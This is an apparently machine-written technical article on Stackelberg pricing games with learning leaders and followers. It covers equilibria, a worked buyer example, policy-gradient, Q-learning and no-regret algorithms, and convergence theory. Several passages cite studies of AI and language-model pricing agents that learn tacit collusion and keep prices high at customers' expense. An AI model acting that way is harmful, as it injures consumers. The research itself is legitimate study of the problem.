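# Leader-follower pricing games in which both sides learn: convergence, price stability and the risk of tacit collusion

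## What is a leader-follower pricing game?

A leader-follower pricing game is a model of a market in which one party, the leader, sets a price or a pricing rule, and one or more followers decide what to do after seeing it. For example, an electricity network that posts tomorrow's hourly tariff is a leader, and the households that then choose when to charge their cars are its followers. Economists also call the model a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in a 1934 book published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). The classical theory assumes that each side knows its best choice, but pricing software often has to find good prices by trial and error. If the leader and the followers both learn this way, each has to adjust to the other's changing choices, and they may not reach the outcome the theory predicts. If the learners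 are sellers, they may also come to charge more than competing firms would, without any agreement to do so.

### Commitment and equilibrium

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Two petrol stations are in a Nash equilibrium if neither could earn more by changing its price while the other's stayed the same. The concept suits players who choose at the same time, or without seeing each other's choices.

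A leader commits to a price when the followers can see it and the leader cannot change it before they act. The leader should then judge each possible price by what it will earn once the followers have responded. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment, judged this way, together with the followers' responses. White, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games*, point out that for this the leader needs to know only its own payoffs and the follower's best-response function, and the follower only its own payoffs. Most of the learning literature concerns leaders that do not know the response function and must estimate it, and it tends to assume short-sighted followers. In the model in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, followers respond to the leader's current strategy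 and ignore any effect on later rounds.

In the textbook version of von Stackelberg's model, two sellers of the same product choose quantities. With a straight-line demand curve and equal costs, the leader sells twice as much as the follower and earns twice the profit. According to Wako and Ohta's *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, von Stackelberg did not expect this to last, because he thought the follower would eventually try to take over the lead and both firms would then act as leaders. The model in which a dominant firm leads on price has a separate origin. *The History of the Static Equilibrium Dominant Firm Price Leadership Model* traces it to a 1906 seminar talk by Karl Forchheimer about a large firm that faces a fringe of small rivals and serves the demand they leave over. Von Stackelberg worked out the analysis in 1934, and George Stigler gave the model its present form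 in 1940.

### A worked example

Suppose a single follower buys q units at price p and gets a net benefit of 10q − q²/2 − pq. One more unit is worth 10 − q to the follower, so it buys until that value falls to the price, which gives q = 10 − p. If the leader's cost is 2 per unit, its profit is (p − 2)(10 − p).

| Price | Units sold | Leader's profit | Buyer's net benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
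| 2 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slope of the profit function is 12 − 2p, which is zero at p = 6. The best committed price is 6, with 4 units sold and a profit of 16.

If the leader treats the quantity as fixed, it calculates its profit as (p − 2)q, which rises by q for each unit increase in price. It therefore wants a higher price whenever the buyer buys anything, even at a price of 6, where it expects to gain 4 per unit increase. But it ignores that the buyer takes one unit less for each unit increase in price, and each lost sale costs the leader its margin, which is also 4 at a price of 6. The two effects cancel there, which is why 6 is the best price. If the buyer and leader had to choose simultaneously, the only Nash equilibria would have a price of 10 or more and no trade, so the leader's entire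 profit of 16 depends on committing to a price first. The commitment must be binding, because once the buyer has ordered 4 units, the leader would gain by raising the price on them.

The total derivative of the leader's profit with respect to its price has two parts, the direct effect of the price and the indirect effect through the followers' responses. The partial gradient includes only the direct effect. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) identifies the indirect effect as what distinguishes a leader from a player who moves simultaneously. Whether a learning leader's updates include this effect considerably affects where learning ends.

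Leaders can sometimes do better still by committing to a random choice. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, the leader has two actions, and the first always gives it more than the second. If the follower plays its own first action, the leader gets 2 from its first action and 1 from its second; if the follower plays its second, the leader gets 4 and 3. The follower gets 1 for matching the leader's action and nothing otherwise. With simultaneous moves, the leader plays its first action, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to a fair coin flip, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 on average if the follower breaks the tie in its favour. A firm commitment to the second action already yields 3, so Garrido-Merchán's further claim that a leader without randomisation captures none of this gain is wrong for these payoffs. In general, though,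 a leader that can commit to any mixture of actions does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The advantage disappears if the follower cannot observe the commitment.

### Three settings under one name

The literature applies the same model to markets that have rather different structures, and what would count as collusion differs among them.

In some leader-follower pricing games, the leader sets a price that its followers pay. In *Learning-Based Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking with Application to Demand-Side Energy Management* (Cianchi, Rahimi Baghbadorani and colleagues, 2026), a grid operator sets 24 hourly network charges for the next day, and households shift their consumption by weighing cost against discomfort. The operator does not know in advance how they will respond. It does not simply maximise profit, because its objective also penalises straying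 from a prescribed average tariff and setting large or volatile charges. In a commercial example, *No-Regret Learning for Stackelberg Equilibrium Computation in Newsvendor Pricing Games* (2024), a supplier sets a wholesale price, then a retailer picks both its order and its retail price. The followers may also be rivals, like the ride-hailing fleets that pay to charge their vehicles in *No-Regret Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Application to Electric Ride-Hailing* (Maddux, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025).

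Here the leader and its followers are on opposite sides of a trade. In the worked example, a price of 6 instead of 2 leaves the buyer 24 worse off and the leader 16 better off. The leader gains this through its own market power, without a partner. Collusion would have to be between suppliers against the retailers they both serve, between buyers who jointly hold back purchases to push a tariff down, or between retailers who keep retail prices high at the expense of shoppers. Arrangements between a supplier and its retailers can even lower prices. Wako and Ohta describe a producer that pays rebates to two retailers so that both compete as leaders. With the demand and cost figures of the worked example, their formulas give a retail price of 6, compared with 7 when one retailer leads and the other follows.

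In some leader-follower pricing games, the leader and the follower are rival sellers. The leader sets its price first, and the follower sells a competing product to the same customers. *On Competing Sellers with Substitutable Goods* (2026) studies a seller that commits to a whole menu of offers before its rival responds, and shows that options no customer picks can deter the rival from certain moves. Any collusion in this setting would be between the leader and the follower, at the customers' expense, but this is also the setting where collusion is hardest to define. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) considers a leader that commits to a high price. The other sellers best-respond with fairly high prices of their own, and every seller ends up better off. Hartline regards the leader's conduct as non-competitive but leaves open whether it is collusion, noting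 that no one could distinguish this leader from an ignorant seller who had picked a high price. In his view the followers are competing, so pricing in sequence can raise prices without any coordination between the sellers.

The leader can be a platform that sells nothing itself but sets the rules for the sellers. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) models a marketplace that decides which sellers its customers see. The platform first fixes its display rule, and the sellers then learn to price under it through repeated play. The platform looks for the rule that leaves consumers best off, so its role is to make it harder for the sellers to collude. This depends on the platform wanting to protect consumers. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may lose less from high prices than its customers do, and might gain from them.

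Evidence does not carry over easily from one setting to another. A proof that a grid operator's tariff converges does not show whether two shops will collude. A price well above cost may be the ordinary equilibrium for the grid operator but a warning sign of collusion between the shops.

### How the players learn

Four kinds of learning algorithm come up repeatedly in this literature.

A *policy gradient* algorithm adjusts a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a seller might charge 5 with probability 0.3, 6 with probability 0.4 and 7 with probability 0.3. After each round, the algorithm makes the price charged slightly more likely if it earned more than expected, and slightly less likely if it earned less. Repeated many times, these small steps tend to raise expected reward. The seller needs no model of its followers, but the results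 of single rounds are noisy, and an update that is too large can spoil a policy that was working.

*PPO*, or proximal policy optimization, is a policy-gradient method designed to avoid large policy updates. For each action it has tried, it computes the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio moves outside a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the data favour, moving it further does not improve the objective. The policy can still change a lot over many updates.

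*Q-learning* keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. After taking an action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way toward the reward it just received plus the discounted estimated value of the best action in the next state. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another. The designer chooses what counts as a state. The algorithm can learn to respond to a rival's price cut if the state includes last period's prices, but it cannot do so directly if there is no state. Hartline stresses that the method assumes a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of consequences. This assumption fails when a rival is also learning.

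Many algorithms guarantee *no-regret learning*, which means that their regret falls to zero or below over time, whatever the other players do. Regret is the average payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the average payoff the algorithm received. The algorithm needs some randomness, because if it always chose the action with the best record so far, an opponent who could predict the choice could make it fail every time. One standard method, exponential weights, chooses an action with higher probability as its accumulated payoff grows. If the learner observes what every action would have earned, its expected regret after n rounds with k actions is at most 2h√(ln k / n), where h is the largest possible payoff. For ten prices and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 3% of h.

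For a leader, "no regret" has two meanings. Suppose the leader in the worked example charges 6 in every round and sells 4 units each time. If those purchases are held fixed, a price of 8 would have earned 24 instead of 16, so the leader has regret even though it is playing its best commitment. White and colleagues use this meaning when they observe that a Stackelberg solution leaves the follower without regret but not necessarily the leader. Personnat and colleagues instead compare the leader's profit with what the best commitment would earn after the followers have responded to it, and by that measure a constant price of 6 has no regret.

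### High prices and collusion

A supracompetitive price is one above the Nash equilibrium of the one-period pricing game, whatever its cause. Tacit collusion is a narrower term. Strictly, it means that sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain from a price cut. Some authors use the term more loosely. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of pricing by language models, distinguishes explicit collusion, for instance through a private channel, from tacit collusion, in which sellers use only public market information. That distinction does not depend on punishment. According to Hartline, current law focuses on explicit agreements, and tacit collusion is legal.

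The usual yardstick is the collusion index:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The profit index is 0 when sellers earn their one-period Nash equilibrium profits and 1 when they earn as much as a single owner of all the firms would. In the default market of *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), unit cost is 1, the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. The paper's claim that only collusion can lift profits above the Nash level is too strong, because Hartline's committed leader does so alone. Hartline also reports Banchio and Skrzypacz's finding that Q-learners with no memory of past prices can reach prices above the competitive level through statistical error.

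Published values of the index are not always comparable. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the same name for a measure based on prices instead of profits. In the standard two-seller demand model that produces the figures above, if both sellers charge 1.70, the price version is 0.50 and the profit version is about 0.71. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) applies the index to the lowest-earning firm, so one seller's gains cannot offset another's losses.

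A low profit index also does not prove competition, since profits can be low because prices are so high that buyers have left. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies markets of mixed language models, therefore reports a price index alongside the profit index and classifies runs separately if their average price is more than 0.3 above the monopoly level. The profit index is undefined for a lone leader that charges its followers, as in the worked example, because the one-period outcome is already the monopoly outcome, which makes the denominator zero.

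## How is the game modelled when both sides learn?

The worked example describes a single sale, but an algorithm needs many rounds to learn. One round also often affects the next. For example, a household that charges its battery tonight buys less power tomorrow. Researchers therefore use a repeated version of the game, called a Stackelberg Markov game, in which conditions carry over between rounds.

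### The formal game

He, Liu and Chen (2025), in *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games*, define the game for one leader and one follower. It consists of:

- a set of states, where a state s might record the charge in a household's battery and the hour of the day;
- two action sets, for instance the tariffs a utility may set and the amounts a household may charge or discharge;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a_L, a_F), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after the leader's action a_L and the follower's action a_F;
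- two reward functions, r_L and r_F, which give each side's payoff for the round;
- two discount factors, γ_L and γ_F, from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward t rounds away counts for γ^t of its value, so with a factor of 0.95 a reward ten rounds away counts for about 60%.

In each round the leader sees the state and acts, and then the follower acts. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026), the follower's policy π_F(a_F | s, a_L) takes the leader's action as an input. Each side i tries to maximise its expected discounted total, E[Σ γ_i^t r_i(s_t, a_L,t, a_F,t)]. The leader commits to a whole policy instead of one price, and that policy covers states that may never occur. For example, a seller could commit to matching any price cut and never have to do so.

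The Stackelberg equilibrium carries over from the single sale, with policies in place of prices. However, He and colleagues define it only as a Nash equilibrium between the two policies. In the worked example, that definition would allow an equilibrium in which the buyer threatens to buy nothing at any price above 3. The leader would then charge 3 and sell 7 units, and neither side could gain by changing its policy alone. But the buyer would have no reason to carry out the threat, because at a price of 4 it would do better to buy 6 units than none. Results about this kind of equilibrium do not automatically apply to a leader that anticipates its follower's response.

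Often neither side sees the full state. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) gives each participant its own observations and lets its policy depend on everything it has observed so far. In this model, a platform sees the prices sellers post but not their costs.

### What makes one side the leader

A party can lead because a rule binds it, as when a network operator must honour the tariff it has published for tomorrow or a platform fixes its display rule before sellers adapt. The leader need not be the side that sets the price. Gerstgrasser and colleagues built a market around the arcade game *Space Invaders*, in which a seller receives five bullets and can fire them or sell them to a buyer who earns ten times as much per hit. For each bullet, the seller posts a price between 0 and 1, the buyer posts the most it will pay, and they trade if the price is no higher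 than the buyer's limit. The researchers trained 25 leaders in each role. The average price was 0.656 when the seller led and 0.235 when the buyer led. With the buyer leading instead of the seller, the seller's payoff fell from about 3.3 to 1.2 and the buyer's rose from 1.0 to 2.4.

A firm can also lead because the other side sees its action before responding. A supplier that posts a wholesale price leads the retailer that sees it before ordering, even if the supplier can post a different price next week. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* uses this order of play, and both sides keep estimates of long-run value. In each state, the leader works out how the follower would respond to each possible action and picks the one with the best estimated result.

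The last way for a side to lead is to update more slowly than the other. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker, such as a lender with a credit-scoring model, and a population that adapts to it. The paper divides time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side updates once, then the faster side updates a fixed number of times. If that number is large enough, the faster side almost reaches its best response before the slower side moves again, so the slower side faces a leader's problem. The decision-maker can choose its own speed, and therefore whether it leads or follows. In some cases, both sides prefer that the population leads.

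These sources of leadership can make different sides the leader. Zrnic and colleagues cite a field study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who found that ride-hailing drivers sometimes log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then return. The company sets every fare and a driver sees it before taking the trip, but the algorithm reacts to supply faster than the drivers change their habits, so the drivers lead on that longer timescale. In contrast, the utility in He and colleagues' electricity simulation sets the price and also updates more slowly. It changes its tariff policy every three days, while the aggregators that manage household batteries update every three hours, or 24 times as often.

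### How followers respond

The simplest assumption is that followers best-respond immediately. This suits buyers who face an easy choice, and it removes the followers' learning from the model. When there are several followers, each one's best choice may depend on the others', so modellers usually assume that the followers reach a Nash equilibrium in response to each choice the leader makes. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) also assumes strong monotonicity, which roughly means that each follower's payoff depends more sharply on its own action than on the others'. This guarantees a single equilibrium, so the leader's payoff from each choice is well defined. Without such a condition, the modeller must decide whether followers break ties in the leader's favour or against it.

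Immediate responses can also make the leader's payoff jump, a problem Personnat and colleagues have to address. A buyer who values a single unit at 8 buys at a price of 8 and refuses at 8.01. If the leader's cost is 2, that 0.01 increase cuts its profit from 6 to zero, and the leader can't predict this drop from the slope of the profit function just below 8.

Short-sighted followers maximise only the current round's reward, which amounts to setting γ_F to 0. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe work by Zhong and colleagues (2023) that pairs such followers with a leader that values future rewards. The assumption concerns how far ahead followers look, not how fast they adapt. It can be badly wrong where storage matters, because a short-sighted household would never pay to charge its battery at night for a saving that only comes the next day.

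He and colleagues assume a follower that plans ahead. It treats the leader's policy as part of its environment and solves its own long-run problem, but does not try to influence what the leader learns. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) allows the follower to try. A buyer might then refuse a price it would otherwise accept, so that the seller underestimates its demand and charges less later. A well-known result in dynamic pricing suggests that a leader cannot learn effectively from such a follower. The paper finds that the leader can still gain from learning when its results are averaged over the types of follower it might face, rather than judged by the worst case.

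No-regret followers adapt gradually. Gerstgrasser and colleagues model buyers with multiplicative weights, a form of the exponential-weights method. An action with a payoff of 1 in a round gains 10% in relative probability over an action with a payoff of 0. Over time the pattern of play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by always taking one fixed action instead. This is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium and applies to the record of play as a whole, so behaviour from round to round may never settle. The researchers stop a run once no buyer could gain more than 0.05 by switching to a fixed action, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1.

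Q-learning followers have even fewer guarantees when several learn at once. Gerstgrasser and colleagues treat learning as finished once neither of their two simulated sellers has changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 rounds, and they note that this does not prove the sellers have reached an equilibrium. However, Q-learners that see past prices can punish each other's price cuts, unlike followers that best-respond to a single round, so a study of collusion between followers needs a model closer to this one.

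When there are very many followers, a *mean-field* model replaces the individuals with a distribution that gives the share of the population in each state taking each action. *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) models a government and its households this way. All households share one policy, which takes the household's own state and the government's action as inputs. Training alternates between improving the households' policy, with the government's held fixed, and improving the government's policy. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2025) also treats the distribution as a result of the leader's policy. In equilibrium, the followers' choices must produce the distribution they expect. The model takes little computation, but it assumes that no single follower can affect the total, so it cannot represent a few large buyers who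 hold back purchases to push a tariff down.

| Follower model | Reaction to a new leader policy | What the leader must know or observe |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate best response | Followers switch at once to their best actions | The response function, or enough observed responses to estimate it |
| Short-sighted | Followers maximise the current round's reward | Responses in each state, and how states change |
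| Planning ahead | Followers maximise long-run reward under the leader's policy | Responses to whole policies, which depend on the followers' discount factor |
| Strategic toward a learning leader | Followers may give up reward now to mislead the leader | How likely each type of follower is, and what each type wants |
| No-regret | Followers shift gradually toward actions that would have paid well | The algorithm; "no regret" alone gives only a loose prediction |
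| Q-learning | Followers re-estimate the value of each action by trial and error | The algorithm and its settings, or a way to run it against each policy |
| Mean field | The population moves to a new distribution | A typical follower's incentives and the distribution, but no individual's behaviour |

### Optimising against an algorithm

If the followers' algorithm does not reliably reach an equilibrium, the leader can optimise against whatever the algorithm does. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* calls this a behavioural Stackelberg problem. Let B(π_L) be the distribution of follower policies that the algorithm produces when the leader uses policy π_L. The leader then looks for the policy that maximises

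J(π_L) = E[leader's total reward when the followers' policies are drawn from B(π_L)].

The ordinary Stackelberg problem is the special case in which B returns exact best responses.

The choice of B can change the leader's best commitment, as in Garrido-Merchán's coin-flip game, described earlier. Gerstgrasser and colleagues analyse the same game with 2 subtracted from each of the leader's payoffs. With the original payoffs, the coin flip can earn the leader 3.5 against an exact best-responder, more than always playing either action. If the follower instead sees one sample of the leader's play and copies it, a leader that plays its second action with probability p earns 2 + p on average. The coin flip then earns only 2.5, and the best commitment is to play the second action every time, which earns 3.

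The behavioural approach is more realistic if its model of the followers is accurate, but errors in that model make it riskier. Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge that a leader optimised against simulated followers may exploit such errors and fail against real followers.

### The Stackelberg POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem for a single agent that cannot see the full state. The Stackelberg POMDP turns the leader's problem into one of these by making the followers' learning part of the leader's environment. A training episode runs as follows:

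1. The followers' algorithm starts afresh, and the leader's policy stays fixed for the whole episode.
2. In the adaptation phase, the algorithm presents the leader with situations from the game, records the leader's actions, and updates the followers' policies. The leader receives no reward.
3. When the algorithm reaches its stopping point, the followers' learning is frozen.
4. In the scored phase, the leader plays the game against the frozen followers and collects its rewards.
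5. A standard method such as PPO updates the leader's policy, giving credit to its actions in both phases.

The last step matters because the leader's actions during adaptation determine which followers it will face. In the coin-flip game with the copying follower, raising p lowers the leader's payoff by 1 per unit of p in the scored phase but raises it by 2 through the follower's response, so the total derivative is +1. An update that counts only the scored phase follows the partial gradient, −1, and on average makes the leader worse off.

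A leader may fail to learn its best policy if the adaptation phase is skipped and the follower best-responds immediately. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, prove this by constructing a game in which neither Q-learning nor a policy gradient can find that policy. The failure can arise because a good policy may rest on a threat. If a seller's promise to match price cuts keeps its rival from cutting, the seller never experiences a price cut and gets no data on how valuable the promise is. In the adaptation phase, the followers' algorithm can still expose the leader to price cuts.

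The leader must not be able to tell the phases apart. Otherwise it could show followers a generous policy while they adapt and abandon it once their learning is frozen, so the policy would no longer be a commitment. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore restrict the leader to policies that depend only on what it has observed within the game. They prove that the best such policy is also the best commitment against the chosen follower algorithm. The proof does not guarantee that PPO will find this policy, so they give the *critic*, the part of PPO that predicts future reward during training, hidden information such as the state of the followers' learning. This information is not given to the policy itself.

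Leaving the adaptation phase unrewarded is a choice about the leader's objective. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that counting rewards from that phase can favour commitments that do worse once followers have adapted, but that it may be appropriate when the followers are people, because the transition matters to them too. For example, a utility company announcing a new tariff could reasonably give weight to the bills households pay while they adjust.

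The method takes a lot of computation because the followers have to learn again for every policy the leader tries. Gerstgrasser and Parkes reduce this computation by training one follower in advance against many random leader policies. In each episode, this follower is told what the leader would do in a few fixed situations and adjusts its play without further learning. On a set of simple repeated games, training took about 50,000 steps in total, whereas the results reported for an earlier method came after 1.28 billion steps. The approach depends on the leader's actions in those few situations being enough to describe its policy, as they are when each player has only two actions and remembers one round.

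Restarting the followers for every trial also limits the method to simulation, because a marketplace cannot make its sellers forget what they have learned. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* relaxes some of the other requirements. Its platform learned about as well without access to the sellers' value estimates and without freezing their learning, although the sellers were still simulated Q-learners.

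## When does joint learning converge, and to which point?

In real markets, a seller changes its price while customers are still adjusting to the previous one. Whether this joint learning converges, and to which point, depends mainly on whether the leader accounts for the followers' response when it updates its price and on how fast each side learns.

### The total derivative

Suppose the leader chooses a number x, such as a price, to maximise u_L(x, y), and the follower chooses a number y, such as a quantity, to maximise u_F(x, y). At a best response r(x), a small change in y gains the follower nothing, so

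∂u_F/∂y = 0 at y = r(x).

This is true for every x, so the left side must stay at zero as x changes. Differentiating it with respect to x gives

∂²u_F/∂x∂y + (∂²u_F/∂y²) · r′(x) = 0,

and therefore

r′(x) = −(∂²u_F/∂x∂y) / (∂²u_F/∂y²).

The implicit function theorem guarantees that a smooth r exists near x as long as the denominator is not zero. The leader's total derivative is then

du_L/dx = ∂u_L/∂x + (∂u_L/∂y) · r′(x).

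When x and y are long lists of numbers, the denominator becomes a matrix that the leader has to invert, which takes a great deal of computation for large neural networks.

For the buyer in the worked example, both second derivatives are −1, so r′(p) = −1 and the buyer buys one unit less for each unit increase in price. The partial gradient is q, and the total derivative is q − (p − 2).

The indirect term vanishes if both sides have the same objective, because ∂u_L/∂y is then zero at the follower's best response. In pricing, their objectives differ, because a seller whose price is above its cost always wants the buyer to buy more than the buyer's best response.

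### Why the slow side leads

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, study two players who learn in small, noisy steps. The leader follows its total derivative and the follower follows its own gradient. Both step sizes shrink slowly enough that learning never stalls (their sums are infinite) but fast enough that the noise averages out (the sums of their squares are finite). The ratio of the leader's step size to the follower's must also shrink to zero. Step sizes in round k of 1/k for the leader and 1/k^0.6 for the follower meet these conditions, and by round 10,000 the leader's step size is about 40 times smaller than the follower's.

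As in Zrnic and colleagues' model, this difference in speed makes the slow side the leader. To the leader, the follower always seems to be at r(x), which is the assumption behind the formula for r′.

A slow leader can also find its total derivative by experiment. Suppose the seller in the worked example charges 5.9, waits for the buyer to adapt, and then does the same at 6.1. It earns 15.99 both times and correctly infers a slope of zero. Without the wait, the buyer would still have been taking 4 units, so the seller would have earned 15.6 and then 16.4 and wrongly inferred that raising the price increases profit.

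Fiez and colleagues prove that both sides converge with probability 1 under these conditions:

- the gradients do not jump, and the total derivative stays bounded;
- errors in the estimated gradients average out to zero;
- for any fixed choice by the leader, the follower's learning would reach the same best response from any starting point, and this response changes smoothly with the leader's choice;
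- a leader facing exact best responses would reach the same point from any start;
- the players' choices stay bounded.

The requirements about starting points are demanding, so the paper also gives a local version of the result, which applies if learning starts close enough to an equilibrium that attracts nearby play. This equilibrium is also local, meaning that the leader cannot gain from a small change but might gain from a large one. For example, adding ten buyers who each take 4 − p units when the price is below 4 to the worked example gives profit two peaks, 17.8 at a price of about 3.27 and 16 at a price of 6, with a dip to 12 at a price of 4. A leader that starts at 5 and follows its total derivative raises its price to 6 and stays there, although it would earn more at 3.27.

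In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, Fiez and colleagues show that every stable resting point of these dynamics is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. They warn that this is not true in general, and that the joint dynamics can also cycle. Pricing games are not zero-sum, because a lower price can raise the total benefit from trade, so a price that settles may not be a Stackelberg price.

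Das, Nortmann and colleagues, in *Learning in Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, extend the two-speed method to games with changing states. They give the follower a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation) so that it has a single best response to each leader policy. When the leader's policy is fixed, the follower's shortfall from that response shrinks exponentially. They prove that when both sides learn, their policies converge to a point where the leader's total derivative is zero and the follower best-responds. They also assume that the follower's matrix of second derivatives is invertible everywhere and that the policy parameters stay bounded. The leader's policy in their model depends only on the current state, although in some games its best policy depends on the history of play.

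### The buyer example

To see both gradients at work, treat learning as continuous and let τ be the leader's speed relative to the buyer's. With the total derivative, price and quantity follow

dp/dt = τ(q − p + 2)

dq/dt = 10 − p − q.

They come to rest only at p = 6 and q = 4, the Stackelberg equilibrium. Deviations from this point grow or shrink at rates λ that solve

λ² + (1 + τ)λ + 2τ = 0.

All the coefficients are positive whenever τ is above 0, so deviations die out at any speed. They oscillate as they shrink if τ² − 6τ + 1 is negative, which happens when τ is between about 0.17 and 5.83. A leader with τ below about 0.17 therefore settles without oscillating. Even at equal speeds, each swing is less than 1/500 the size of the one a full cycle earlier. This game therefore converges without a slow leader, although the general theorem requires one.

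With the partial gradient, the leader's rule becomes dp/dt = τq, so the price rises as long as the buyer buys anything. The table compares the two rules for τ = 0.1, starting from a price equal to cost.

| Time | Price, total derivative | Units sold | Price, partial gradient | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 5.58 | 4.55 | 7.37 | 2.97 |
| 20 | 5.96 | 4.05 | 9.15 | 0.96 |
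| 40 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 9.91 | 0.10 |

The partial-gradient leader raises its price past the best price at about time 6 and keeps raising it until trade stops. This happens at a price of 10 unless the leader is fast. From the same start, a leader with τ above 0.25 passes 10 before the buyer has stopped buying, so trade stops at a higher price. The price then stays there, because a seller with no sales has a partial gradient of zero. Slowing the leader down only delays the end of trade.

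Some learning systems nonetheless rely only on a difference in learning speeds. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains two parts of one game-playing system as a slow leader and a fast follower, and drops the indirect term because it requires too much computation. Both parts are trained to reduce prediction errors, so their objectives largely coincide and the omission probably matters much less than it would between a seller and a buyer.

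A leader that includes the indirect term but misjudges the buyer can settle at the wrong price. If it believes that the buyer takes k units less for each unit increase in price, it follows q − k(p − 2) and comes to rest at

p = (10 + 2k) / (1 + k).

The correct value, k = 1, gives a price of 6. The price settles at 7.33 with k = 0.5 and at 4.67 with k = 2. Profit is about 14.2 at both of these incorrect values, and learning converges as reliably as before. A leader that allows only for the buyer's next learning step makes a similar mistake. Fiez and colleagues discuss one such method, LOLA, by Foerster and colleagues. In the buyer example, LOLA amounts to setting k to the buyer's step size, so with a step size of 0.1 the price settles at 9.27.

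### Alternating best responses

He and colleagues use a different scheme, in which the two sides take turns learning. The follower learns its best response to the leader's current policy, and then the leader learns its best policy against that fixed follower policy. The cycle repeats until the leader's policy stops changing.

Let d_F be the most the follower's best response can change per unit change in the leader's policy, and let d_L be the most the leader's best response can change per unit change in the follower's policy. One full round of best responses multiplies the distance between any two leader policies by at most d_L·d_F. If this product is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that the leader's policy converges to the same point from any starting policy.

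Without this condition, play may cycle. Suppose a network operator places a charge on one of two hours, and households can use power in either. The operator wants the charge on the hour with more consumption. It charges for the first hour, the households move to the second, the operator moves the charge there, and the households move back. The operator would do better by committing to an even split between the hours, but this alternating process never reaches it.

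A *softmax* policy, also called a Boltzmann policy, can stop the cycle. It gives better actions a higher probability instead of always choosing the best one. If both sides choose each hour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a × advantage)), where a is their sensitivity to the advantage, then d_L and d_F are both a/2, and their product is below 1 when a is less than 2. With a = 1, the share of the charge on the first hour goes from 100% to 39%, then 53%, then 49%. With a = 4, the share ends up jumping between about 2% and 98%.

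He and colleagues also round policies to a grid of spacing ε, which keeps near-ties between actions from flipping the choice. If |A_L| and |A_F| are the numbers of actions, they bound the leader's final distance from the equilibrium policy by

[(1 + d_L + 2|A_L| + 2d_L|A_F|) / (1 − d_L·d_F) + 1] · ε

after log(2/ε) / log(1/(d_L·d_F)) rounds. With ten actions each, d_L = d_F = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this takes four rounds, but the bound is 0.43, which would allow about a fifth of the probability to be on the wrong actions. Reducing ε to 0.001 takes six rounds and lowers the bound to 0.043. Each round includes a complete learning problem for both sides, so the data requirement is much larger than these counts suggest.

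A more serious limitation is that the theorem and the error bound both assume that each side's exact best response is unique and never jumps. In a game with finitely many actions, a unique best response puts all its probability on one action, so as the other side's policy changes gradually, the response can only stay the same or jump to another action. Taken literally, the assumptions therefore hold only if neither side's best action ever depends on the other's policy, which excludes any game of interest here.

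Entropy regularisation avoids this problem by making the best responses smooth. He et al. prove that d_L and d_F are then finite and shrink as the regularisation strength ρ increases. They conclude that learning converges, but the guarantee also requires the product of d_L and d_F to be below 1. Suppose both sides have a discount factor of 0.95, and the constants for how sharply rewards and transitions change with actions are both 1. The formula then gives a bound of about 38/ρ for each side, so the guarantee needs ρ to exceed 38, even though a change of action can alter one round's reward by at most 1. This is a worst-case bound, so much less regularisation may work in practice.

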